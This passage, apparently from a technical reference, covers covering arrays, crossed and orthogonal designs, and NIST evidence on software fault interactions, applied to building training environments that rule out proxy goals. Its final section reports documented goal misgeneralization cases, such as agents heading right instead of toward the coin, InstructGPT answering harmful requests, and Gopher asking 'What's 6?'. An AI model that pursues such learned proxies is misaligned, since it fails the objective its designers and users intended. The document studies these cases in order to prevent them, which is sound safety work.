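A designer who knows the objective has an easier job. The corresponding problem, which Bshouty calls an identity test, is only to decide whether an unknown function equals a given one. The designer needs a set of configurations on which every other simple function gives at least one wrong answer.

Suppose the objective has *a* relevant factors, which the designer can set independently of the others. A crossed design pairs each chosen configuration of the other factors with every setting of the objective's factors. If the chosen configurations form an array of strength *b* − 1, then every proxy with at most *b* relevant factors fails in at least one row of the crossed design, provided the objective isn't constant, meaning that it recommends different outcomes in at least two configurations. The elementary proof below was derived for this reference,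 not taken from a published theorem.

**Substitute proxies.** A substitute proxy doesn't depend on the objective's factors, so it selects the same outcome in all the rows that combine a given configuration of the other factors with each setting of the objective's factors. At least two different outcomes are correct under the objective across those rows, so the proxy must be wrong in at least one of them.

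A conditional proxy uses at least one of the objective's factors, so it depends on at most b − 1 factors outside the objective. If the proxy and the objective disagree in some configuration, the array of strength b − 1 has a row with the same values for those outside factors. The crossed design combines that row with every setting of the objective's factors, so at least one of the resulting configurations shows the same disagreement.

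The conditional argument also covers proxies that use only some of the objective's factors, so together the two cases cover every proxy with at most b relevant factors.

The substitute argument needs only two rows. In the toy game, these are two levels that are identical except that the coin is at the right-hand end in one and on the ledge in the other. Together they refute every proxy that ignores the coin, no matter how many other factors the proxy uses or how it combines them.

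Telling conditional proxies from the objective takes more rows. With one two-valued objective factor and b = 2, the other factors need an array of strength 1, which has two rows, all 0s and all 1s. Crossing these with the two values of the objective factor gives four rows, however many other factors there are. In the toy game, where the objective factor is the coin's position, the rows are 000, 100, 011 and 111.

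These four crossed rows are worse than the original table by the usual measure, because the post and the background always have the same value, so two of their four value pairs never appear. But the crossed rows rule out every proxy with at most two relevant factors, including the exclusive-or proxy that earned full reward in every row of the original table. The designer doesn't need to separate the post from the background if neither can serve as a proxy for the coin.

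For b = 3, the array for the other factors needs strength 2. Ten rows are enough for 126 two-valued factors, so the crossed design has 20 rows. About 73 million different functions use at most three of the 127 factors, and "get the coin" is the only one that gives the right answer in all 20 rows. An ordinary array of strength a + b = 4 would need at least 40 rows, four times the ten needed at strength 2.

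The table below compares the two approaches for one objective factor and 126 others, each with two values. The crossed designs for b = 2 and b = 3 use the smallest possible arrays. The other figures come from the random-row bound, so smaller designs probably exist in those cases.

| Most relevant factors a proxy can have (b) | Rows in the crossed design | Rows in an array of strength b + 1 on all 127 factors |
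|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 111 |
| 3 | 20 | 294 |
| 4 | 222 | 719 |
| 5 | 586 | 1,685 |

When the objective has several relevant factors, the designer needs less than strength b − 1. If a proxy ignores any of them, some pair of settings differs only in that factor and has different correct answers under the objective. The proxy gives the same answer in both settings, so it fails in one of them. A proxy that passes must therefore use all a of the objective's factors, which leaves at most b − a others. When b is at least a, an array of strength b − a on the other factors is enough.

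For example, suppose the objective is to take a gold coin and avoid a silver one, so both the coin's position and its colour matter. With b = 3, a = 2 and 126 other two-valued factors, strength 1 is enough, and the crossed design has 4 × 2 = 8 rows. Strength b − 1 = 2 would require 40 rows.

A design needs at least v^a × CAN(b − a, k − a, v) rows, where k is the total number of factors. A proxy can match the objective except when the objective's factors take one particular setting and b − a other factors take particular values. Such a proxy has at most b relevant factors, and only a row with exactly those values exposes it. Each setting of the objective's factors therefore needs its own set of rows, in which the other factors form a covering array of strength b − a. The four and 20 rows above are the minimum for those cases.

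Crossing requires many rows for complicated objectives because of the factor v^a. Ten two-valued objective factors already have 1,024 settings. A designer who can't include them all can still refute every substitute proxy with two rows, but is no longer guaranteed to refute every conditional proxy.

### What the proof leaves open

The guarantee applies only to configurations that the designer can build. In Jin and colleagues' shopping app, customers can pay by gift card only for domestic orders with same-day delivery. No permitted test can therefore distinguish a fault that occurs with gift cards and domestic addresses from one that occurs with gift cards and same-day delivery. Similarly, if a game's generator can't put a coin on a ledge in a cave, no training level will reveal that an agent ignores such coins. That agent may still fail if it encounters one in another game.

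The labels or rewards must also be correct. Some combinations appear only once in the 20-row design, and if the reward is wrong in one of those rows, a conditional proxy fits the data perfectly and the objective does not. Repeating the design three times would protect against a single wrong label, because the objective would then fail to match at most one label, while every proxy with at most three relevant factors would fail to match at least two.

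The right function may be hard to find even when the data are correct and rule out all the simple alternatives. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a "junta barrier" for learners that see only uniformly random examples. It is difficult for them to find the relevant factors faster than by trying every possible set. Their fastest known algorithm takes roughly k^(0.6d) steps to learn a d-junta, a function that depends on at most d of the k factors. A learner that can choose its own configurations needs only polynomially many steps in k and 2^d.

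Random examples can be very unhelpful when the function is exclusive-or, because knowing only some of its factors doesn't help predict the output. Monotone functions, whose output never falls when a factor changes from 0 to 1, are much easier because each relevant factor is correlated with the output on its own. "Get the coin" is monotone, but other objectives may not be.

The proof is about which functions fit the data but doesn't predict which one a neural network will learn. The 20 rows can't include every combination of three other factors, so a network could fit all 20 with a proxy that depends on four factors, or memorize the answers. It could also learn a simple proxy that the data refute, if the rows that contradict it are too rare to affect training much.

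## Does coverage remove correlation or only perfect correlation?

A covering array of strength 2 guarantees that no factor predicts another without error, but one factor may still predict another most of the time. A designer can ask for more: that all correlations between factors are small, or that they are zero. The number of rows depends heavily on which of these the designer wants:

| Aim, for every pair of two-valued factors | Rows for 126 factors | Rows for 100,000 factors |
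|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values appears | 10 | 21 |
| Correlation below 0.2 (random rows, 95% probability) | 634 | 1,302 |
| Correlation exactly zero | 128 | at least 100,001 |

Here the correlation between two factors is the share of rows in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. This equals the usual correlation coefficient when each factor is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half.

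### Ten rows for 126 factors

The ten-row table for 126 factors has five 0s and five 1s in every column. Two of its columns might be

1111100000 and 1111010000

The two columns contain all four pairs of values, but they agree in eight of the ten rows, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the first column is the coin's position and the second is the post's position, an agent that goes to the post finds the coin 80% of the time.

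Every factor in the table has a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 with 25 of the others, and of 0.2 or −0.2 with the remaining 100.

If two columns are balanced, meaning each has as many 0s as 1s, a pair of values can be missing only if the columns are identical or opposite. Coverage therefore excludes only correlations of exactly 1 and −1 between balanced columns. Two such columns can agree in all but two of N rows and still contain every pair, which gives a correlation of 1 − 4/N, or 0.996 in a table of 1,000 rows. Coverage excludes a little more when columns are unbalanced. For example, it rules out a table in which the post stands on the ledge only when the coin is there too.

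Could a better ten-row table do without these correlations? Statisticians call a two-valued table supersaturated if it has fewer than k + 1 rows for k factors. Bulutoglu and Cheng (2004), in *Construction of E(s^2)-optimal supersaturated designs*, give a lower bound for balanced tables of this kind. Divided by N² to put it in terms of correlations, it implies that the average squared correlation is at least

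(k − N + 1) / [(k − 1)(N − 1)]

For 126 factors and ten balanced rows, the minimum average squared correlation is 0.104. The ten-row table reaches this minimum, since its average is (25 × 0.36 + 100 × 0.04) / 125 = 0.104. The only way to reduce the average for these factors is to add rows.

Sometimes a couple of extra rows greatly reduce the worst correlation. *On the E(s^2)-optimality of two-level supersaturated designs* (Androulakis, Chatterjee and Evangelaras, 2025) studies a method that starts from an orthogonal array and adds a column for the exclusive-or of each pair of factors. Applied to a 12-row array for 11 factors, the method gives 11 + 55 = 66 columns, no two of which have a correlation above one third in absolute value. Covering 66 factors takes at least ten rows, so two more rows lower the worst correlation from 0.6 to 0.33.

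### What zero correlation costs

Zero correlation needs so many rows because an N-dimensional space can contain at most N mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors. If we write the two values of each factor as +1 and −1, each column becomes a vector of N numbers. In an orthogonal array of strength 2, any two columns agree in half of the rows, so the products of their entries add up to zero and the columns are orthogonal. Each column also adds up to zero, so it is orthogonal to a column of 1s. Together with the column of 1s, the k factor columns make k + 1 mutually orthogonal vectors, so N must be at least k + 1.

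For 126 factors the bound is 127, but the number of rows must be divisible by four, so the designer needs 128. The designer can construct them by taking all 128 combinations of seven two-valued factors and making a column from the exclusive-or of each non-empty set of those seven. This gives 127 columns, any two of which are uncorrelated.

For other sizes, designers can use Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. A Hadamard matrix with N rows gives an orthogonal array for N − 1 factors. For about twenty years, nobody knew whether one with 668 rows existed. In August 2026, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced matrices for the twelve missing sizes below 2,000. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) verified them in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*. A matrix is now known for every multiple of four below 2,000, so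 a designer with fewer than about 2,000 factors can nearly always get within three rows of the minimum.

Higher strengths require many more rows. *Improved Bounds for Nested Orthogonal Arrays* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof of Rao's general bound, which extends the argument above. At strength 4, the exclusive-or of any two factors must also be uncorrelated with every factor and with the exclusive-or of any other pair. This adds a vector for each pair of factors, for a total of 1 + 126 + 7,875 = 8,002 vectors. The table compares Rao's bound with the number of rows known to be enough to cover 126 two-valued factors.

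| Strength | Rows that are enough for every combination to appear | Rows needed for every combination to appear equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | at least 127 |
| 3 | 111 | at least 252 |
| 4 | 293 | at least 8,002 |
| 6 | 1,682 | at least 333,502 |

The size of an orthogonal array grows like k raised to half the strength (rounded down), while the size of a covering array grows like log k. Dropping the requirement that 0 and 1 be equally common doesn't help much, because according to *Approximate Private Quantum Channels*, the orthogonal array's growth rate applies to any independent factors that aren't constant.

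Factors can also be uncorrelated in pairs but dependent in larger groups. In the 128-row table, the exclusive-or of any two columns is another of the 127 columns. If one column records the coin's position, 63 different pairs of other columns each determine that position exactly, even though no single factor in those pairs helps predict it alone.

Orthogonal arrays differ in whether a factor can coincide with the exclusive-or of two others. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a review of methods for finding the few factors that matter, compares two arrays for 11 factors. In the 16-row array, some factors do coincide with the exclusive-or of two others. In the 12-row array, which Plackett and Burman proposed, each factor has a correlation of plus or minus one third with the exclusive-or of any two others. Every combination of values of three factors therefore appears once or twice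 in the 12 rows, which makes the array a covering array of strength 3 as well as an orthogonal array of strength 2. Twelve rows is also the minimum for covering triples of ten factors, so in this case a designer gets zero pairwise correlation without extra rows.

### Keeping correlations small

With thousands of factors, the designer can settle for correlations that are small but not zero, and random rows are enough to achieve this. Suppose a program sets every entry by an independent coin flip. In each row, two given columns agree or disagree with equal probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, then says that their correlation reaches e in either direction with probability at most

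2 × exp(−N × e² / 2)

There are fewer than k²/2 pairs of columns. The probability that any pair reaches e is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each pair, which is less than k² × exp(−N × e² / 2). To keep this below d, the designer needs

N ≥ (2/e²) × ln(k²/d)

For 100,000 factors, e = 0.2 and d = 0.05, this gives 1,302 rows, about 1.3% of what an orthogonal array would need. Including a column of 1s in the calculation adds less than one row and also ensures that the columns are nearly balanced. Every pair of values then appears in more than 10% of the rows.

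For smaller designs, an orthogonal array needs fewer rows than random sampling. With 126 factors, the formula gives 634 random rows, five times as many as the orthogonal array, which removes the correlations altogether. At these settings, random sampling needs fewer rows only above about 820 factors. Few designers will list that many, so the orthogonal array is usually the better choice at strength 2.

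At higher strengths, random rows can come close to balance with far fewer rows than an orthogonal array needs. For 126 factors, 993 random rows are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the exclusive-or of every set of up to four factors is nearly balanced, with the shares of 0s and 1s differing by less than 0.2. An orthogonal array of strength 4 needs at least 8,002 rows.

Computer scientists study such tables as small-bias sets, in which the exclusive-or of every non-empty set of factors is nearly balanced. Bshouty (2016), in *Derandomizing Chernoff Bound with Union Bound*, constructs small-bias sets with a number of rows proportional to k/e². If only sets of up to t factors matter, the number grows with log k instead of k. Bshouty also considers tables in which every combination of t values appears within a fraction e of its fair share. Leaving out smaller terms, these take about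 2^t × log k / e² rows, and his lower bound has the same form. Near-balance therefore needs roughly 1/e² times as many rows as coverage, and no table can avoid most of that increase.

### Covering each combination several times

Another way to strengthen a covering array is to require every combination to appear at least λ times, where λ is called the index of the array. For two-valued factors at strength 2, any two columns must then agree in at least 2λ rows and disagree in at least 2λ rows, so their correlation is at most 1 − 4λ/N in either direction. Ordinary coverage has λ = 1, which gives only a weak limit. The correlation falls to zero when λ = N/4, and the table is then an orthogonal array.

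Copying a covering array ten times raises its index to ten but leaves every correlation unchanged. Raising the index with new rows is better and usually takes fewer rows in total. Calbert and Dougherty (2022) prove in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* that, for a fixed strength and number of values per factor, the size of the smallest array with k factors and index λ grows in proportion to log k + λ, while the size of a copied array grows in proportion to λ × log k. For 2,000 factors with seven values each and strength 6, their upper bound rises from 5,964,087 rows for single coverage to 9,073,425 for tenfold coverage, an increase of only 52%.

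Calbert and Dougherty recommend repeated coverage for testing systems that don't always behave the same way, since a fault may not show up the first time. Designers of training environments have a similar reason to use it, because a single row may have a wrong reward or too little influence on the network. Hiess and Kampel's balanced arrays also set a maximum number of appearances, which prevents some combinations from dominating the others.

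### Crossing the objective with everything else

A designer who knows the objective doesn't need to remove every correlation. A correlation between the post and the coin matters, but one between the post and the background may not. A crossed design completely removes the first kind of correlation and doesn't address the second.

The 20-row crossed design pairs each row of the ten-row table for the 126 other factors with both coin positions, so an agent can't infer the coin's position from those factors. Any rule that ignores the coin is right in exactly ten of the 20 rows, even if it combines all 126 other factors.

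This is a stronger guarantee about the coin than the 128-row orthogonal array gives, because in that array a rule that uses two other factors can be right in every row. It doesn't contradict the lower bound of k + 1 rows, which applies only when all the factors must be uncorrelated. In the crossed design, the post and the background can still have a correlation of 0.6.

That remaining correlation affects conditional proxies. An agent that gets the coin under open sky but goes right in caves fails in five of the 20 rows, because five of the ten contexts are caves. If the agent instead goes right only in caves where the post is on the ledge, and that pair of values appears in just one context, it fails in one row and earns full reward in the other 19. Of the 31,500 pairs of context values, 3,150 appear only once.

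If the 128-row orthogonal array were the set of contexts, every pair of context values would appear in 32 of them, and the same agent would fail in 32 of 256 rows, or 12.5%. No design can guarantee a higher rate for every such proxy, because two context factors and the coin have eight combinations of values, and at least one of them must appear in no more than an eighth of the rows. Whether the increase from 5% to 12.5% is worth 236 more configurations depends on how often a network must be trained on a distinguishing configuration to learn from it, which can only be measured in training experiments.

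### Giving some rows more weight

The designer can also keep the table unchanged and vary how often each configuration appears in training. In a procedurally generated game, this means generating more levels from some rows than from others. Rows that share a context should have equal weights, or the context will predict the coin's position.

For example, suppose the designer suspects the proxy that fails in one row of 20. If both rows of that context get a weight of 3 and the other 18 rows keep a weight of 1, the total weight is 24. The distinguishing row then makes up 3/24, or 12.5%, of training, the same share as in the 256-row design.

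The drawback is that training relies more heavily on fewer contexts. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 24² / 36 = 16, so the 20 rows are equivalent to about 16 equally weighted ones. Each of the other rows also drops from 5% of the total weight to about 4.2%.

Weights can't solve the problem for all proxies at once. Each of the ten contexts contains 315 pairs of values that appear in no other context, so raising the weight of one context makes the pairs found only in another rarer. Equal weights give the best worst case, and a designer should depart from them only to target a particular suspected proxy. Weights also can't make 126 factors uncorrelated in ten rows, because the orthogonality argument still works when each product is multiplied by the weight of its row. At least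 127 rows must have nonzero weight.

Reweighting is more common with existing datasets. In a dataset of 1,000 examples where two balanced factors agree 95% of the time, removing the correlation requires a weight of 10 for each of the 50 examples in which they disagree and about 0.53 for each of the other 950. This reduces the effective sample size to 190. The correction requires coverage, because if the factors always agreed, there would be no examples of disagreement to emphasize.

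The loss grows when a method tries to decorrelate every variable. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that weight samples to make all the input variables independent. These methods remove bias in theory, given unlimited data, but on finite datasets they reduce the effective sample size and make the fitted model less reliable, especially when the variables are strongly correlated. The paper proposes averaging several sets of weights computed from different random starting points, which lowers the variance.

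*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) instead avoids removing correlations among the variables that actually determine the outcome, which preserves more of the effective sample. Crossing is similarly selective, but it works before any data exist. It decorrelates the objective from the other factors and leaves those factors correlated with one another. It also gives every row the same weight. A designer who can still choose the configurations should therefore cross the objective with the other factors first, and use weights only for combinations that remain too rare.

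## Do real software failures depend on only a few factors?

Every design so far assumes a limit on how many factors a proxy can use. Software testers make a similar assumption about bugs. Since the late 1990s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have checked that assumption against records of real failures.

Studies of software failures count the conditions each failure requires. A condition is a factor that must have a particular value, or a value in a particular range, for the failure to occur. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes. This failure has two conditions, so a covering array of strength 2 will trigger it if 20 minutes is one of the values included for time. The counterpart in training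 is a conditional proxy that goes wrong for a single combination of values. For example, the toy-game agent errs only in configuration 111, so its failure has three conditions.

### Counting conditions in failure reports

The first NIST study, by Wallace and Kuhn, covered 15 years of US medical-device recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 came with enough information to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of values would have detected 97% of these faults. The other three needed more than two conditions, and the most complicated needed four. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) lists those four: the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged, and the battery was charged.

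Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, read 194 reports marked "Verified, Fixed, Critical" from the Mozilla web browser's public bug database and 171 reports from the Apache web server's. From each description, they worked out how many conditions were needed to reproduce the bug. For example, one Mozilla bug left the "subscribe" window blank until the user typed a search term, and they counted one condition because opening the window was enough to reproduce it. In both projects, more than 70% of the bugs needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Their percentages imply that about six Apache bugs and one Mozilla bug needed six conditions, so the case for using arrays of up to strength 6 began with about seven bug reports.

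Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo then analysed 329 error reports from a large distributed system that NASA was building to collect and store scientific data. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, at most two triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%.

In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) present these results alongside two more datasets, one on network security software and one on TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The table gives the percentage of failures that need at most the stated number of conditions to occur.

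| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA system | 67 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Mozilla | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Apache | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Testing every pair of factor values would catch between 53% and 97% of failures, a range too wide to predict the share for a new program. At strength 4, the range narrows to 89% to 100%.

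Results can also differ between types of bug in the same program. The Remote Agent, planning software that ran NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help, was the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, according to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000). Kuhn and colleagues report that tests covering all pairs of conditions found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a workable plan, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Nobody tested all combinations of three or more conditions, so it isn't known how many conditions together triggered the missed bugs.

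A tutorial from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security institute, adds failures from the MySQL database, the NeoKylin operating system and others, and still none needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum for "thousands of failure reports". That total is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NIST's collection includes 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, 93% of which needed only one condition and none more than three.

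### Why the numbers are small

One explanation is that most conditions in programs involve only a few variables. Kuhn and colleagues counted the variables in 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions from avionics software. About 74% contained one variable and 98% contained at most three. Roughly one in 400 contained more than six, and the largest had 19.

Failures tend to depend on more variables than a typical branch tests. One reason is that branches are nested. If faulty code runs only when the pressure is below 10 and, inside that branch, the volume is above 300, each branch tests one variable but the failure depends on two. Another reason is that ordinary use and routine tests try nearly every single value and many of the pairs, so programmers find the simple faults early and the ones that remain need more conditions. The model in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker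 and Kuhn, 2016) combines the distribution of branch conditions with the proportion of combinations that testers have tried, and it closely reproduces the observed distribution of faults.

The model makes the pattern easier to believe for hand-written software, but it gives little reason to expect it in neural networks, which have no hand-written branches. We therefore need separate evidence about how many factors learned proxies depend on.

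### When is testing "effectively exhaustive"?

One or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that if no failure in a program needs more than t conditions, an array of strength t triggers every failure, and running the remaining configurations would reveal nothing new. For 20 inputs with ten values each, NIST's generator produces a strength-4 array of 48,374 tests, compared with 10^20 possible configurations.

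The conclusion depends on knowing t, and Kuhn and colleagues admit that a tester never knows it in advance. They suggest estimating t from the history of similar software and adding a margin. For example, if no failure in a class of applications has ever required more than four conditions, a tester would cover all combinations of five.

It also depends on each factor having few discrete values. Real inputs such as time and pressure are continuous or have very large ranges, so testers divide them into equivalence classes and assume that the program treats every value in a class alike. A tester of the medical device might have divided elapsed time into "up to 30 days" and "more than 30 days" and used 60 days to represent the second class. The tests would have covered every combination of classes without reaching day 31. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues prefer the term "pseudoexhaustive"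 for most real systems.

Some failures also depend on the order of events, which a table of settings does not specify. The Mars Pathfinder, for example, failed after a complicated series of events deadlocked its software. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for real-time software for this reason. The warning also applies to games, because the designer's factors fix how a level starts but not the order in which the agent meets the things in it.

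The tester must also be able to recognize a failure. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, an earlier article with the same title as the 2010 guide, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) call this the most glaring practical problem, because 1,000 test inputs are of little use without the 1,000 correct outputs. The easiest way around this is to check only for crashes, but that would miss goal misgeneralization, which doesn't cause a crash.

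Finally, the fault must cause a visible failure whenever its combination appears. Suppose an online form rejects an invalid title before it checks the surname. A test with a bad title and a bad surname then stops at the title and never reaches a fault in the surname check. Similarly, a level with the coin on the ledge does not distinguish "go right" from "get the coin" if an enemy kills the agent near the start.

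### How reliable are the counts?

The medical study left out 233 recalls, more than two thirds of the total, because they lacked enough information. The overall detection rate could be anywhere from 31%, if testing all pairs would have caught none of the faults in those recalls, to 99%, if it would have caught all of them. The published 97% therefore describes well-documented faults, and the data don't show whether the others were similar.

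The condition counts from the bug databases can be too high or too low. Kuhn and Reilly point out that Apache users often reported a long list of settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, which inflates the count. Mozilla reports often named a function that triggered the bug. That looks like one condition, but the function may set several others, so the true count could be higher. Some reports named only a web page that caused the failure, and others were too vague to classify. The seven bugs recorded with six conditions may have needed fewer.

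Selection is a more serious problem, because the databases contain only bugs that somebody found. A failure that requires seven conditions on two-valued factors occurs in one random configuration out of 128. If each factor has ten values, it occurs in one out of ten million, and a user who runs into it may be unable to reproduce it. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, found that hard-to-reproduce bugs, which software engineers call Mandelbugs, involve more factors on average. Kuhn and Reilly's Mozilla sample contained only bugs that developers had verified and fixed, which probably favours the easy ones.

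If selection explained everything, failures in finished products should need more conditions than failures in software under development, because testers have already removed the easy bugs. The evidence is mixed. The medical devices were finished products, and their failures were among the simplest. But only 17% of failures in the network security products, which were also finished, involved a single condition. Famous failures can also be simple. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, and a single zero in a database field disabled the USS Yorktown.

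A better answer comes from programs small enough to test exhaustively, because their known faults aren't just the ones that happened to be discovered. NIST states that in multiple studies, tests covering all four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing found. This is good evidence for small programs, but larger ones may have faults that depend on more factors.

The TCAS data avoid the same problem in a different way. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* reports that these faults were seeded, meaning researchers planted them on purpose, whereas all the others arose naturally. Researchers at Siemens had made 41 faulty versions of the module, two thirds of them by a single change such as replacing "≥" with ">" or dropping a condition. The module has 12 inputs, which allow 460,800 configurations. Kuhn and colleagues ran about 17,000 tests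 that covered all combinations of two to six inputs. The tests covering pairs exposed 53% of the faults, and those covering five-way combinations exposed them all.

The testers knew how many seeded faults there were, so 53% is a true detection rate, while the percentages for Mozilla and Apache leave out every bug that nobody found. The seeded faults were also harder to trigger than the natural ones in the other datasets, so including them doesn't make the interaction rule look better than it is. However, the seeded faults are artificial, and the people who made them decided what a realistic fault looks like.

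### The case against stopping at pairs

Pairwise testing became popular well before anyone had counted how many conditions it takes to trigger real failures. Bach and Schroeder (2006) subtitled their critique, *Pairwise Testing*, "A Best Practice That Isn't". Bach likes combinatorial testing in general, but he writes that the hype around pairwise testing "must be debunked". Kuhn and colleagues at NIST largely agree on the numbers. In their 2010 guide, they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and isn't sufficient for mission-critical software.

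The argument for pairwise testing is that testers' usual methods may be worse. Kuhn and colleagues describe ten projects at six companies in which two small teams tested the same application at the same time. One team chose tests in its usual way and the other used a tool that generated pairwise tests. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total, including every defect the other teams found. Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, founded a company that sells such a tool. Even taken at face value, the result only favours pairwise tests over unsystematic choice. It doesn't show what higher-strength tests, or a random selection of the same size, would have found.

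### Random tests of the same size

When factors have two values, random tests cover nearly as many combinations as a covering array of the same size. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compared arrays from NIST's generator with equally large random suites and found that with 15 or more two-valued factors, the random suites covered at least 96% of the combinations at strengths 2 to 4. The gap is wider when factors have many values. With 20 factors of ten values each, an array of 215 tests covered all pairs of values, while 215 random tests covered 89%.

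Whether 89% is enough depends on the number of faults. A random suite that covers 89% of pairs has an 89% chance of triggering one particular two-condition fault. With ten such faults, if they are independent, the chance of triggering all of them is about 30%. Training environments resemble the ten-fault case because the designer wants every likely proxy to fail somewhere, and the agent may learn any one that doesn't.

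In one comparison in the 2010 guide, however, a pairwise suite detected slightly fewer failures than random tests. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that the random tests happened to include more of the larger combinations. In their example, random tests covered 50% of four-way combinations and 31% of five-way combinations, while the pairwise array covered 43% and 22%. An algorithm that packs pairs into as few rows as possible isn't designed to cover larger combinations. A designer who isn't sure what strength is needed may therefore do better to add some random rows to a small array than to search for an even smaller one.

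Theory supports the same conclusion when any combination of values is possible. *Formal analysis of the probability of interaction fault detection using random testing* (2012) proves that random testing approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing as the number of features grows. It also proves a minimum probability that random testing will find a fault at any strength, even when the budget is too small to finish a covering array. But when some features can't occur together, random testing can do arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing. In experiments, *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* found that combinatorial and random testing normally differed by only 10% to 30% in how often they hit the combinations that cause failures.

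These comparisons assume that covering more combinations means finding more faults. Qin, Cui and colleagues tested this assumption in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), using 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and several command-line programs. For each of 32 test scenarios, they calculated R², the share of the variation in faults found that coverage accounts for. Coverage of three-way combinations worked best, with an average R² of 0.59. Its R² reached 0.95 in one scenario for the search program grep but was only 0.04 in one for the compression program gzip.

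Qin and colleagues see the success of strength 3 as consistent with the older finding that about 90% of faults need at most three conditions. But their own explanation suggests that three may just be the strength at which suites of this size differ most. Many suites cover every pair, so they have the same coverage at strength 2, while at strength 4 and above there are so many combinations that the measure becomes insensitive. The gzip result is also a reason to be cautious about judging a set of training environments by its coverage alone.

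### One failure is enough for a tester

A tester needs to trigger each fault only once. After the medical device has failed on day 31, a programmer can study that run and correct the code, however many other runs passed. All the fault rates above rely on this, because they count a fault as detected if at least one test triggers it.

The 20-row crossed design works as a test suite even if a conditional proxy fails in only one row, because that one failure exposes it. In training, however, nobody reads the failing run and repairs the agent. The low reward changes the network's parameters slightly, and the other 19 rows, where the proxy agrees with the objective, then reward the same behaviour again. Training therefore corrects the agent only if the failing row changes the network more than the other 19 reinforce the old behaviour.

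## How many factors do the proxies learned by neural networks involve?

In a game with 127 two-valued factors, 20 crossed rows refute every proxy with at most three relevant factors. Refuting proxies with five can take as many as 586 rows, so it helps a designer to know how many factors learned proxies usually have. NIST measured the number of factors involved in software failures, but nobody seems to have done the same for proxies across many trained networks. There are documented cases and some closely related experiments.

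### The documented cases

Langosco and colleagues describe four cases of goal misgeneralization, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes five more. Neither group counted factors, so the counts below are interpretations of their descriptions.

| Case | The right choice depends on | What the model did instead | Factors in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | where the coin is | went right | 0 |
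| Maze I | where the cheese is | went to the upper right corner | 0 |
| Maze II | where the line is | went to the yellow object | 1 |
| Keys and Chests | whether there are enough chests for more keys | collected all the keys first | 0 |
| Monster Gridworld | whether monsters are present | often collected shields either way | 0 |
| Tree Gridworld | how many trees are left | chopped as fast as possible | 0 |
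| Linear expressions | how many variables are unknown | asked at least one question | 1 |
| Cultural transmission | the correct order of the targets | followed its partner | 1 |
| InstructGPT (a language model) | whether an answer would do harm | gave informative answers either way | 0 |

In every case, the proxy and the objective together involve at most two factors, so an array of strength 2 would include a configuration where they disagree. Most of the proxies ignore the factor that matters. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Collecting surplus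 keys only wastes time, so these levels penalize the proxy only because later rewards count for less.

The linear expressions case is a conditional proxy. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of exactly two unknown variables. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

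The 89% preference for colour over shape in Maze II comes from 102 trials, not counting those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the yellow gem. In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent continued to use the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the training data already contradicted that proxy.

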